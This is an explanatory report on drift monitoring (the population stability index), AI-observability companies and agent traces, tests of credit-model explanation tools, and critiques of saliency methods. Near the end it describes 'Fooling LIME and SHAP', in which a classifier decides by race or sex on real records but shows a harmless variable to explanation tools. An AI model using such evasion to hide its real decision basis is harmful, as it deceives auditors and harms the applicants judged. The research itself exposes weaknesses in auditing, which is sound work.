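| Predicted risk | Share then | Share now | Change | ln(now ÷ then) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |
| Total | | | | | 0.1374 |

The change and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The high-risk band contributes more than the low-risk band because its share has nearly doubled, while the low-risk band has lost less than a third of its share.

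*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index to a 1994 work by Lewis, who also supplied the usual rule of thumb. The lender does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. The invented lender's 0.137 is therefore a moderate shift. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* calls a shift severe at 0.2 and advises users to check whether the thresholds correspond to any change in the model's performance.

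That is sensible advice, because the thresholds are arbitrary and the index depends on how the lender draws the bands. If the invented lender merges its medium and high bands, the shares in the two remaining bands go from 50% and 50% to 35% and 65%. The index for the same applicants then falls to 0.093, a level that requires no action.

Small samples cause false alarms. Even if the population hasn't changed, chance makes the index average roughly $(B-1)/n$ for $B$ bands and $n$ applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants that is 0.18, which is in the range that calls for an investigation. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case a million times, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples. The invented lender's 0.137 would be weak evidence of a shift if it came from 40 applicants, since chance alone would produce a value that high about 6% of the time. If it came from 1,000 applicants,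 it would be conclusive evidence of a shift, but it wouldn't show that the shift was a problem.

Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index misses real shifts in large samples. They simulated samples of 500 applicants from a population whose true index was 0.1, and the measured index reached 0.25 in no more than 0.03% of them. This criticism is less convincing because 0.1 is far below 0.25, so the larger samples gave the answer that Lewis's rule intends. Whether a shift of that size should prompt a rebuild depends on what it costs the lender.

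An ordinary significance test doesn't settle that either. With a million applicants, moving a tenth of a percentage point of them from the invented lender's low band to its high band would be statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first state the largest change it will tolerate in any band's share of applicants, such as 5 percentage points, and then use a threshold adjusted for the number of applicants and bands. The tolerance also limits the change in average predicted risk. If the three bands have default risks of 2, 6 and 15%, and each band's share changes by at most 5 points, the average can change by at most 1.15 percentage points (5% of the sum of the three risks).

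The start-ups adopted the population stability index (PSI) from banks and applied it to models of every kind. Arize published a guide to the index, as did Coralogix, the company that bought Aporia. Coralogix's *A Practical Introduction to Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses a credit-scoring model to introduce the measure.

### Harmless drift and silent failure

Drift in the applicants and errors in the model are different things, as the invented lender's three bands show:

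| | Shares in the bands | Actual default rates | Average predicted risk | Average actual default rate | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When built | 50, 30, 20% | 2, 6, 15% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 |
| New advertising | 35, 30, 35% | 2, 6, 15% | 7.75% | 7.75% | 0.137 |
| Recession | 50, 30, 20% | 4, 12, 30% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 0 |

In the second row, an advertising campaign has brought in riskier applicants. The model rates them as riskier and predicts their defaults correctly. The lender may want to raise its prices or approve fewer people, but it has no reason to rebuild the model.

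In the third row the applicants look exactly as before, but twice as many default. The index stays at zero because it compares only the applicants' scores. du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that scorecards for collecting overdue debts can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for customers to pay.

They also describe a case in which the data change although the people haven't. A scorecard treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender checks everyone's credit file to decide whom to send advertising, which adds an enquiry to every file. The scorecard now rates many people as riskier than they are. A drift alarm would be useful here, but the index can't distinguish this case from the advertising campaign, so someone has to find out why the enquiries rose.

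Monitoring only the average predicted risk can miss drift, because the average may barely move if one input variable shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk. Monitoring software therefore tracks each variable separately. In a model with hundreds of inputs, however, some will nearly always be drifting.

Attribution helps the team decide which alarms matter. TruEra used it to divide a change in the average score among the input variables. The invented lender could do the same with the 1.95 percentage points that separate the first two rows of the table:

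| Input variable | PSI | Change in average attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 0.41 | 0.05 points |
| Recent credit enquiries | 0.19 | 0.50 points |
| Card utilisation | 0.08 | 1.30 points |
| All others | Below 0.05 each | 0.10 points |
| Total | | 1.95 points |

An engineer who started with the largest PSI would have investigated time at current address, which has so little weight in the model that its drift hardly matters. Card utilisation accounts for two thirds of the rise, although it would not have triggered an alarm under the usual rule.

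This works only for changes in the model's output. In the recession, the inputs and the model's scores stay the same, so the average attributions do too. The lender learns of the failure when borrowers start missing payments.

### Four companies and what became of them

Arthur, in New York, raised $15 million and then $42 million. Adam Wenchel, its co-founder and chief executive, told TechCrunch that the $42 million round was the largest ever for a company that monitored machine-learning models. Arthur's staff grew from 17 to 55 between the two rounds. Wenchel also described software that automatically adjusted a model's outputs to meet a customer's chosen standard of fairness.

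In lending, such adjustments could break the law they were meant to help lenders follow if they depended on an applicant's group. US lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and outside mortgages they generally may not ask about either. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), a study of US fair-lending law co-written by two Arthur researchers, criticized research on fair machine learning for often ignoring the law.

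Arthur still appears to be independent. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a September list of ethical AI platforms, ranked it tenth and listed Wenchel as chief executive. Arthur released its evaluation engine as open-source software in March 2025, according to *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models* (Gülen, 2025). It now mainly promotes software that finds the AI agents running inside a company, lists them and applies rules to them. Arthur (2026) announced in January that Google's cloud customers could buy this product through Google's marketplace.

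In its review of 2025, Arthur reported monitoring more than a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. If each request used 2,000 tokens, a billion tokens would be only 500,000 requests, or about 1,400 a day across all of Arthur's customers. The review didn't include revenue, so it is hard to tell whether the change of product has worked commercially.

The clients of Aporia, an Israeli company founded in 2019, included the insurers Lemonade and Munich Re, the delivery company DoorDash and the car-hire company Sixt, according to Verdict. Aporia raised about $30 million in all. Coralogix, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, bought it in December 2024 for an estimated $50 million in cash and Coralogix shares, according to Calcalist's *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency*. Aporia's chief executive and chief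 technology officer stayed to run a new AI research centre for Coralogix.

WhyLabs came out of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and three of its founders had worked at Amazon. Investors valued it at $37 million after a $10 million round in 2021. In 2025 it closed and released its platform as open source, and its founders went to Apple. According to a European Commission notice found by GeekWire, Apple acquired the right to hire certain employees and a non-exclusive licence to WhyLabs' intellectual property. Because the licence was non-exclusive, WhyLabs could still give its code away. Neither company disclosed a price.

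Arize, which Jason Lopatecki and Aparna Dhinakaran founded in 2020, did far better. It raised $70 million in February 2025, and on 13 August 2026 the monitoring company Dynatrace agreed to buy it for $915 million. Dynatrace (2026) said about $815 million of this would be cash and the rest share awards for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. The deal had closed by 2 October, when Daws (2026) published *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*.

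| Company | Known funding | Outcome | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | $57 million in two rounds | Apparently independent | None |
| Aporia | About $30 million in all | Sold to Coralogix, 2024 | About $50 million |
| WhyLabs | $10 million in 2021 | Closed; founders joined Apple, 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Arize | $70 million in its 2025 round | Sold to Dynatrace, 2026 | $915 million |

Aporia's price was about 1.7 times its total funding, a modest return for investors in a young software company. Arize's price was 13 times its 2025 round, but a smaller multiple of its total funding because it had also raised money earlier.

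Dynatrace was paying mainly for growth. It expected Arize to add about 2 percentage points to its annual recurring revenue growth in the financial year ending in March 2027. Dynatrace (2026) reported $2.05 billion of annual recurring revenue at the end of the previous year, so Arize would contribute about $41 million, and the price was about 22 times that. Dynatrace also expected the purchase to lower its operating margin by 1.75 percentage points, or roughly $40 million on its forecast revenue for the year.

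### Why one company sold for so much more

One common explanation for the weaker outcomes is that customers could get the same tools free. Anyone can calculate Shapley values with the SHAP library, and the population stability index can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The large technology companies also bundled explanation tools with their other services. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates Shapley values and monitors them for drift, and Google's cloud service offers both Shapley values and integrated gradients. Microsoft and IBM each released a free library of explanation methods in 2019.

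The dates count against free tools as the main cause. SHAP appeared in 2017, before any of the four companies had much of a business, and all four technology companies were offering explanation tools by the end of 2020. Investors put $42 million into Arthur and $22 million into Aporia in 2022, when the free alternatives were well known. Free tools probably made it hard to charge for calculating explanations. But a bank also has to connect the calculation to its models, store the results and decide who gets the alarms, and it may prefer to pay someone for that.

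A company can also give software away and still sell for a high price. Arize has offered Phoenix, its tool for recording and testing language-model applications, as open source since 2023. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026) reports more than 2 million downloads a month and treats Phoenix as a way to reach developers, some of whom then bring the paid product into their companies. The figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but it suggests wide use.

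Bundling by general monitoring companies matters more. Dynatrace, Coralogix and their rivals already recorded whether customers' websites and databases were working. NAND Research notes that Datadog, Splunk and New Relic had all added some language-model or agent monitoring to their existing products. A customer who already pays one of these companies has less reason to buy a separate monitor from a start-up. This helps explain why Aporia and Arize sold to such companies, but not why one sold for 18 times as much as the other.

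Spending on language models and agents explains more of that gap. Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* (2026) quotes Dynatrace's chief executive, Rick McConnell, telling investors that monitoring used to check whether software was running and now also has to check whether its answers are right. Dynatrace's *State of SRE Platform Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of the engineers responsible for keeping software reliable named monitoring AI models as their top use. The $915 million is strong evidence that Dynatrace believes its own forecast, but the survey is weak evidence of demand because Dynatrace sells that monitoring.

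However, the other three companies had also turned to language models, so that was evidently not enough. Aporia was already detecting false statements by language models when Coralogix bought it, WhyLabs sold filters that blocked harmful prompts and answers, and Arthur had built tools for comparing language models. Arize was sold 20 months after Aporia, when many more companies were using agents, and it had Phoenix. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of Arize's timing from that of its popularity with developers.

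Little of this had to do with regulation. Dynatrace did not mention lenders, insurers or a duty to give reasons when it announced the purchase. Aporia's client list included two insurance companies, a delivery company and a car-hire firm. The last two needed to know that their models worked but did not have to send adverse action notices.

### What a trace of an agent records

For an agent, the basic record is a trace, a log of one task from start to finish. The software divides it into steps called spans, one for each call to a model, search for documents or use of a tool. According to Arize's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, each span contains inputs and outputs, the reasoning the model wrote, the arguments it passed to a tool, the cost and the time taken. Arize wrote a public format for these records, OpenInference, which builds on the OpenTelemetry standard for ordinary software.

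Here is an invented trace from an insurer's agent. A customer has asked how much the insurer will pay for a stolen bicycle.

| Span | What went in | What came out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | The question and the agent's instructions | A plan to check the customer's policy | 1.2 |
| Tool call | The customer's policy number | Policy renewed in March 2026 | 0.2 |
| Document search | "Stolen bicycle limit" | The 2024 policy booklet, with a limit of £500 | 0.3 |
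| Model call | Everything above | "You are covered for up to £500" | 2.1 |

The limit rose to £1,000 in the 2026 booklet, so the answer is wrong. An engineer can see from the trace that the search returned an old document, and can fix the search without changing the model. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) describes this kind of tracking, which covers how an agent's steps run, how it calls tools and where errors occur.

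The software can also score the output, as TruLens does. A groundedness check would give this answer the top score, because £500 is the limit in the 2024 booklet. A check against the correct limit would catch the error, but someone would have to supply that limit first. Scores are still useful for sorting traces. Arthur's *October 2025 Release Notes* (2025) describe a viewer that lets engineers filter traces by evaluation result and type of step, which is much quicker than reading thousands of them.

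Dynatrace promises that customers will understand both what happened and why. In the bicycle case, the trace shows that the wrong booklet led to the wrong limit, which is a useful kind of "why". It doesn't show why the model used a 2024 booklet when it had just received information that the policy was renewed in 2026. The model may never have compared the dates, or it may have compared them and treated the limit as unchanged. The trace would contain the same four rows in either case.

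The model's written reasoning can't answer the question, just as it couldn't for the agent that refunded £400 instead of £40. The trace records the agent's behaviour in enough detail to find many faults, but it contains none of the billions of calculations that produce that behaviour between the input and output of each model call.

Engineers can learn more by experimenting. Arize lets them replay a failed request, so they could put the dates in bold, run the last step again and see whether the answer changes. They would need access to the network's internal activity to see what happens inside it, and companies that rent a model over the internet generally can't get that access.

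## The FinRegLab and Stanford test of seven vendors' tools

Lenders that bought explanation software in the early 2020s had little besides the vendor's word to show that its explanations were accurate. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, tested such software with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave identical credit models to seven vendors: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They checked the vendors' explanations against the models and compared them with results from free versions of SHAP, LIME and other methods.

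Blattner and colleagues first published results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work. JPMorgan is a large lender and Flourish invests in financial technology, so both could gain if regulators became comfortable with complex credit models. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, was one of the outside experts who commented on the report.

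### The data and the credit models

The researchers used data from one of the three national credit bureaus on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained models on about half of the applicants to predict whether someone would fall seriously behind on a card or go bankrupt within 24 months, and kept the other half for testing. Each applicant had 652 input variables, including flags for missing and extreme values. Lenders had turned down about 250,000 of the applicants, so nobody knew whether these people would have repaid.

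The researchers built two simpler models and two more complex ones, and four vendors contributed six more in total. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Input variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
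| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Vendors' six models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

One vendor used only 20 variables in a model designed to be readable. The researchers did not say which score was its own, but the lowest of the six was 0.844, so it beat their 44-variable logistic regression and came within 0.027 of the best model. This gives some support to Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models, although the researchers did not set out to compare them with opaque ones.

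### Testing explanations without an answer key

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a score from a model with 652 inputs, so the researchers couldn't mark an explanation right or wrong. They measured fidelity by checking whether the variables a tool selected were related to the model's prediction, and consistency by counting how often two tools selected the same variables. They defined usability as whether the information helped people do what the regulation intended, such as improve an application.

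To test adverse action notices, the researchers drew 3,000 applicants to whom the boosted-tree model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as rejected. For each applicant and model, the vendors had to select the four variables that did most to cause the rejection. Five vendors did this, and the researchers added four sets of answers from free software. Four of the nine sets contained the variables with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. Two were based on the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, and three on LIME.

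The first fidelity test compares similar applicants. Suppose a tool attributes an applicant's rejection to high card utilisation, a missed payment, a thin file and several recent credit enquiries. The researchers find another person with nearly the same values for those four variables and check whether the model rejects them too. If it approves them, something outside the four variables must have mattered.

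The second test changes the four selected variables and runs the model again. Amounts and counts move by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data. Yes-or-no variables flip, and categories change at random. Changing the four selected variables should lower the predicted risk more than changing four random variables or the four variables most closely correlated with the selected ones.

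### What happened to the predictions

| Model | How the tool chose four variables | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Rejected applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
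| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

These figures are averages. On the complex models, 3 to 6% of similar applicants were approved for the four tools that used positive SHAP values. The LIME tools ranged from 20 to 42%, and the worst of them did worse than random selection. The two tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP values when sorting them, and so could list a strength as a reason, averaged about 19%.

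Even with the best tool, changing the four variables it identified brought only 15% of rejected applicants under the 10% cutoff. Each input has little influence in a model with hundreds of them, and many of the 3,000 applicants started far above the cutoff.

LIME beat SHAP in the second test on the logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did well because it fits a straight-line model, but the design of the test may also have helped, because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to a variable rather than how much the variable contributed to the rejection. For example, an applicant might be four standard deviations worse than the baseline on late payments, which add 0.5 to the log-odds of default per standard deviation, and one standard deviation worse on card utilisation, which adds 1.0. Late payments then contribute 2.0 and utilisation contributes 1.0, so SHAP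 ranks late payments first. But improving each variable by one standard deviation lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for late payments and 1.0 for utilisation.

A tool can pass the first test by selecting a variable that the model never uses. In Merrick and Taly's example of a removals company, the model uses only sex, but all the good lifters are men. If a tool wrongly selected lifting ability for a man who lifts well, it would still pass, because every similar applicant would also be a man and get the same prediction. It would fail the second test, because changing lifting ability doesn't change the prediction. The positive-SHAP tools did well in both tests on the complex models, which is much better evidence than either result alone.

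The second test also covered explanations of five of the vendors' own models. Changing the four selected variables lowered the average predicted risk by 6 to 10 points and brought 11% to 38% of applicants under the cutoff. But for three of the five models, the first two variables affected the prediction more than the last two only about half the time. A lender that has to list factors in order of their effect would need a more reliable ranking, although the test's emphasis on sensitivity could partly explain the inconsistent ranking.

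### How often the tools agreed

On the logistic regression, two tools that both used positive SHAP values shared an average of 2.4 of their four variables. On the complex models, they shared 1.8, and two LIME tools shared only 0.3.

Some of these disagreements are trivial. One tool might select the average change in all card balances and another the change in store-card balances. The researchers therefore sorted the variables into broader categories and counted again. For the complex models, the number of matches out of four was:

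| What counts as a match | Number of categories | Positive-SHAP tools | LIME tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same variable | Not grouped | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| Same type of information and loan product | 56 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Same type of information | 14 | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| Same loan product | 4 | 3.10 | 2.41 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping variables or allowing for correlations resolves most of the disagreement between the better tools. The table supports this only in its last row, where "credit card" counts as a match whether the problem is a missed payment or a high balance. Grouping the variables into 14 types of information, such as credit utilisation or age of account, is closer to the reasons in a decline letter, but it removes only about a fifth of the disagreement, from 2.21 mismatches to 1.75. The correlations are also moderate, averaging 0.45 between variables in the same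 position on two positive-SHAP tools' lists, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

If a lender's reason codes were about as broad as these 14 types, two good tools would agree on only slightly more than half the reasons in a four-reason letter. The rules allow this disagreement because they let lenders use different methods. But it means a lender can't confirm one vendor's reasons by buying a second vendor's tool.

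Changing the model made more difference than changing the tool. The variables that the same positive-SHAP tool selected for the boosted trees overlapped by only 30% with those it selected for the larger neural network, and by 25% with those for the logistic regression. The reasons given to an applicant could therefore change when the lender replaced its model, as Hall and colleagues warned. This isn't necessarily an error, because two models can reach similar scores using different variables.

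### Finding a way to be approved

Although the law doesn't require it, the researchers also asked the vendors to identify changes that could get each rejected applicant approved within 12 months. They told the vendors which variables could change in that time and in which direction, and how much such variables usually changed. Some vendors started with the variables with the highest SHAP values and adjusted them by trial and error. Others used automated searches to find the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval.

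For the logistic regression, the changes the tools proposed would have got an average of 80% of applicants approved. One tool reached 100% with four changes per applicant, but 52% of those changes were larger than any in the data. For the boosted trees, the average was 36%. The best tool reached 98%, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many for anyone to follow. The worst tool reached 7% with four changes per applicant.

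On the vendors' own models, the tools got between 0 and 67% of applicants approved. The most encouraging result came from a tool that got 31% approved with about three changes each, nearly all within the usual range. Another reached 27%, but its changes lowered the predicted risk by only 2 points on average. Many of its applicants were probably close to the cutoff or already under it, because the researchers had chosen the 3,000 applicants using a different model.

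For about a third of applicants, a vendor's advice shared no variables with the reasons it had given for the rejection. Two vendors' advice to the same applicant had nothing in common in 62 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Many variables are also hard to change without affecting others. An applicant told to reduce card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, which would count against them in the next application.

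### Explaining the whole model

For model risk management, the vendors had to select the ten variables that mattered most across all applicants. The researchers changed all ten and measured the drop in average predicted risk. In 14 of 16 cases, the variables picked by SHAP-based tools produced a larger drop than either random or closely correlated variables. The two exceptions were both on the boosted trees, the kind of model lenders favour.

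The researchers then gave the vendors data from a different period and asked what had changed in the models' behaviour. Some methods searched the new data for variables that had drifted, using measures such as the population stability index. Blattner and colleagues found no evidence that these methods explained the change better than the original lists of important variables. This fits the problem with drift alarms, which can flag a variable the model hardly uses.

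### Why removing a flagged variable did so little

For the fairness test, the researchers inferred applicants' ethnicity from names and addresses. Vendors had to find the ten variables that contributed most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Most tools that combined a variable's importance to the model with its correlation to ethnicity did this well.

To check a tool's choice, the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of the selected variable. On the boosted trees, this raised the adverse impact ratio (the ratio of the groups' approval rates) by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a randomly chosen variable. Tools that did not consider a variable's importance beat random selection in fewer than half of the tests.

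But a lender that knew the sources of the gap still did not know how to close it. Two vendors recommended dropping the variables most responsible and retraining the model. At best, this narrowed the gap but made the model much less accurate. At worst, it made the boosted-tree model less accurate without narrowing the gap. An earlier workshop paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), reported much the same result.

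The cause is probably overlap among the variables. A credit file may record mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate variables. If a lender drops the first, the retrained model can get much of the same information from the other two, and the gap remains. Dropping enough variables to remove that information also removes much of what predicts default. Reweighting worked better as a test because it changed the correlated variables too. People with equal numbers of 30-day late payments are likely to have similar numbers of 60-day ones.

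Three automated searches did much better. The researchers' own version, called joint optimisation, added the gap to the error that the model tries to reduce during training. In outline, it solves

$\min_{\theta}\left[L_{\text{risk}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{|\bar{f}_{\text{minority}} - \bar{f}_{\text{white}}|}{\sigma_f}\right]$

As in Zest's formula, $\theta$ is the model's internal weights, $L_{\text{risk}}$ is its prediction error, and raising $\lambda$ trades accuracy for fairness. $\bar{f}$ is a group's average predicted risk, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of all the predictions. A second search combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, the technique Zest sells. The third tried many combinations of variables and training settings without using ethnicity, and someone else had to compare the resulting models for fairness. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine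 Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) attributes the success of automated methods to the larger number of variables they take into account.

The table gives approval rates for the fairest boosted-tree model from each search, assuming the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk under 20%. False approvals are applicants who received credit and then defaulted.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Change in false approval rate for minority applicants |
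|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 | None |
| Search 1 | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | +7 points |
| Search 2 | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | +8 points |
| Search 3 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | +16 points |

Search 3 has the best ratio, but it also raised the approval rate for white applicants by 8 points, so some of its improvement came from approving more applicants overall. A lender that wanted to keep its losses constant would have to lower the cutoff, which might undo some of the improvement.

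The automated searches generally raised the ratio by about 0.10 while lowering AUC by about 0.025. The improvements persisted in a new sample with more minority applicants. When the researchers withheld ethnicity data for that sample, two of the searches still worked, but achieving the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by another 0.01 to 0.02. No search was best for every model and measure of fairness.

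### How much the results apply to products today

A lender can't use the results to choose a vendor. The researchers replaced the vendors' names with labels that changed between parts of the report, so readers can't tell whether Fiddler's explanations were better than Arthur's, or whether one company did well throughout. TruEra did not take part. Some vendors skipped tasks or did work outside their usual service.

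In the adverse-action test, free tools did about as well as the vendors' tools that used the same method, so lenders had little reason to pay a vendor for accuracy. They might still pay for software that stored the results and connected to their systems.

The credit models were also less refined than those a lender would use. The researchers did not spend months selecting variables or run the usual fairness reviews, and they acknowledge that the gaps between groups were probably larger than in a working model. They couldn't test how the tools turn scores into the reason codes that applicants read, because the credit bureau required them to hide some variable names from the vendors.

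The applicant data is about 15 years old, and the products have changed since the tests. Arthur and Fiddler have turned to monitoring AI agents, which the tests did not cover. The findings about SHAP and LIME should stay relevant longer, because those methods still work much the same way.

Later work mostly supports the view that a good method can still give unstable reasons. In Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation, switching between two reasonable baselines changed the leading reason for about a third of declined applicants. Blattner and colleagues grouped their results by method and did not measure the effect of the baseline separately. Two tools could therefore score well on their tests while ranking different reasons first.

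An explanation can beat random variables without naming the best ones, as a 2026 example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. For their imagined applicant, a two-reason letter based on Shapley values names late payments and recent enquiries, and fixing both lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Fixing late payments and utilisation would lower them by 7, because high utilisation raises them in combination with a short credit history. The Shapley pair would still easily beat two random variables. Blattner and colleagues compared the tools' choices with random and correlated variables, but not with the best possible set of four, so their results don't show how much better the explanations could have been.

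## Laboratory tests of attribution and saliency methods

Blattner and colleagues tested explanations of realistic credit models, so they did not know which reasons were right. Academic researchers have run more artificial tests, such as replacing a network's weights with random numbers or building a classifier that decided on race alone. Four studies from 2018 to 2022 made the main criticisms of saliency maps and feature attribution. Researchers were still repeating, narrowing and answering these criticisms in 2026.

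### Randomising a network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image network has learned. Training sets the weights that let a network recognise a bird. With random weights, the network recognises nothing, so a map that depends on what it learned should change completely. Most of the researchers worked at Google Brain, and Julius Adebayo later co-founded the interpretability company Guide Labs.

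"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomised the network's weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing.

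A second test shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The researchers trained a network on the shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising them. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how the network connects images with labels.

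| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the output at each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses slopes at the last convolutional layer to mark whole regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates slopes but discards negative ones on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Failed |
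| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply slopes by pixel values | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. An analyst could easily mistake a crisp outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

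The mixed result for integrated gradients comes from the multiplication. Here are four invented pixels with a black baseline, and slopes that stay constant between the baseline and the image:

| Brightness | Trained slope | Score | Random slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. In saliency maps that ignore signs, as many do, the pixels rank in the same order before and after randomisation, and the shape of the object remains visible. If the signs are kept, the order reverses. Similarly, Inception v3's maps without signs stayed visibly similar through several steps of randomisation. With signs, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

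### Objections to the randomisation test

A method that produced a new map of random noise for every network would pass this test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uncorrelated noise scores close to the best possible value on one of the similarity measures that Adebayo's group used. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why the gradient method does well on the test.

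Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by replacing patches of each image with blurred copies and checking whether the output changed most where a method's scores were highest. Guided backpropagation now clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Binder and several co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in this comparison, but their proof about noise doesn't depend on it.

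Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a correct map will leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to expect maps to change completely after the first few steps, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation barely changed after all 17.

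In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld offer a better explanation, that the pictures were too simple. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld put a rectangle or a circle beside the digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network. In another experiment, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both objects.

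Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, but these are enough to show that failing the test on one set of pictures doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. They agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from mediocre ones.

Most later researchers treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, lists it among the standard measures of fidelity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient. The test can still expose a problem, as in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), where randomising the last three layers of an image network left the maps from one variant of LRP almost unchanged (rank correlation of about 1.00).

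The result of a randomisation test can depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps for 28 images before and after randomising a whole network. For one method, cosine similarity was high, at 0.96, because both maps were smooth. But the rank correlation was −0.16, and the most important tenth of the image overlapped by 11%, about what chance would produce. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity of the six methods, 0.63, but its overlap was 22.5%, more than twice the chance level. It also did well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applied the test to a model of the Earth's weather.

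### A biased classifier with harmless explanations

Many of the altered applications that LIME and Kernel SHAP feed to a model describe people who couldn't exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built a classifier that decided by race or sex alone when a record looked real, and by a harmless variable when it looked artificial. The explanations rely heavily on the artificial records, so they tend to name the harmless variable.

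The researchers used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table shows how often the protected variable lost first place in the explanation, although it was the only variable the original biased classifier used:

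| Data | Protected variable | LIME, one harmless variable | SHAP, one harmless variable | SHAP, two harmless variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | Sex | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

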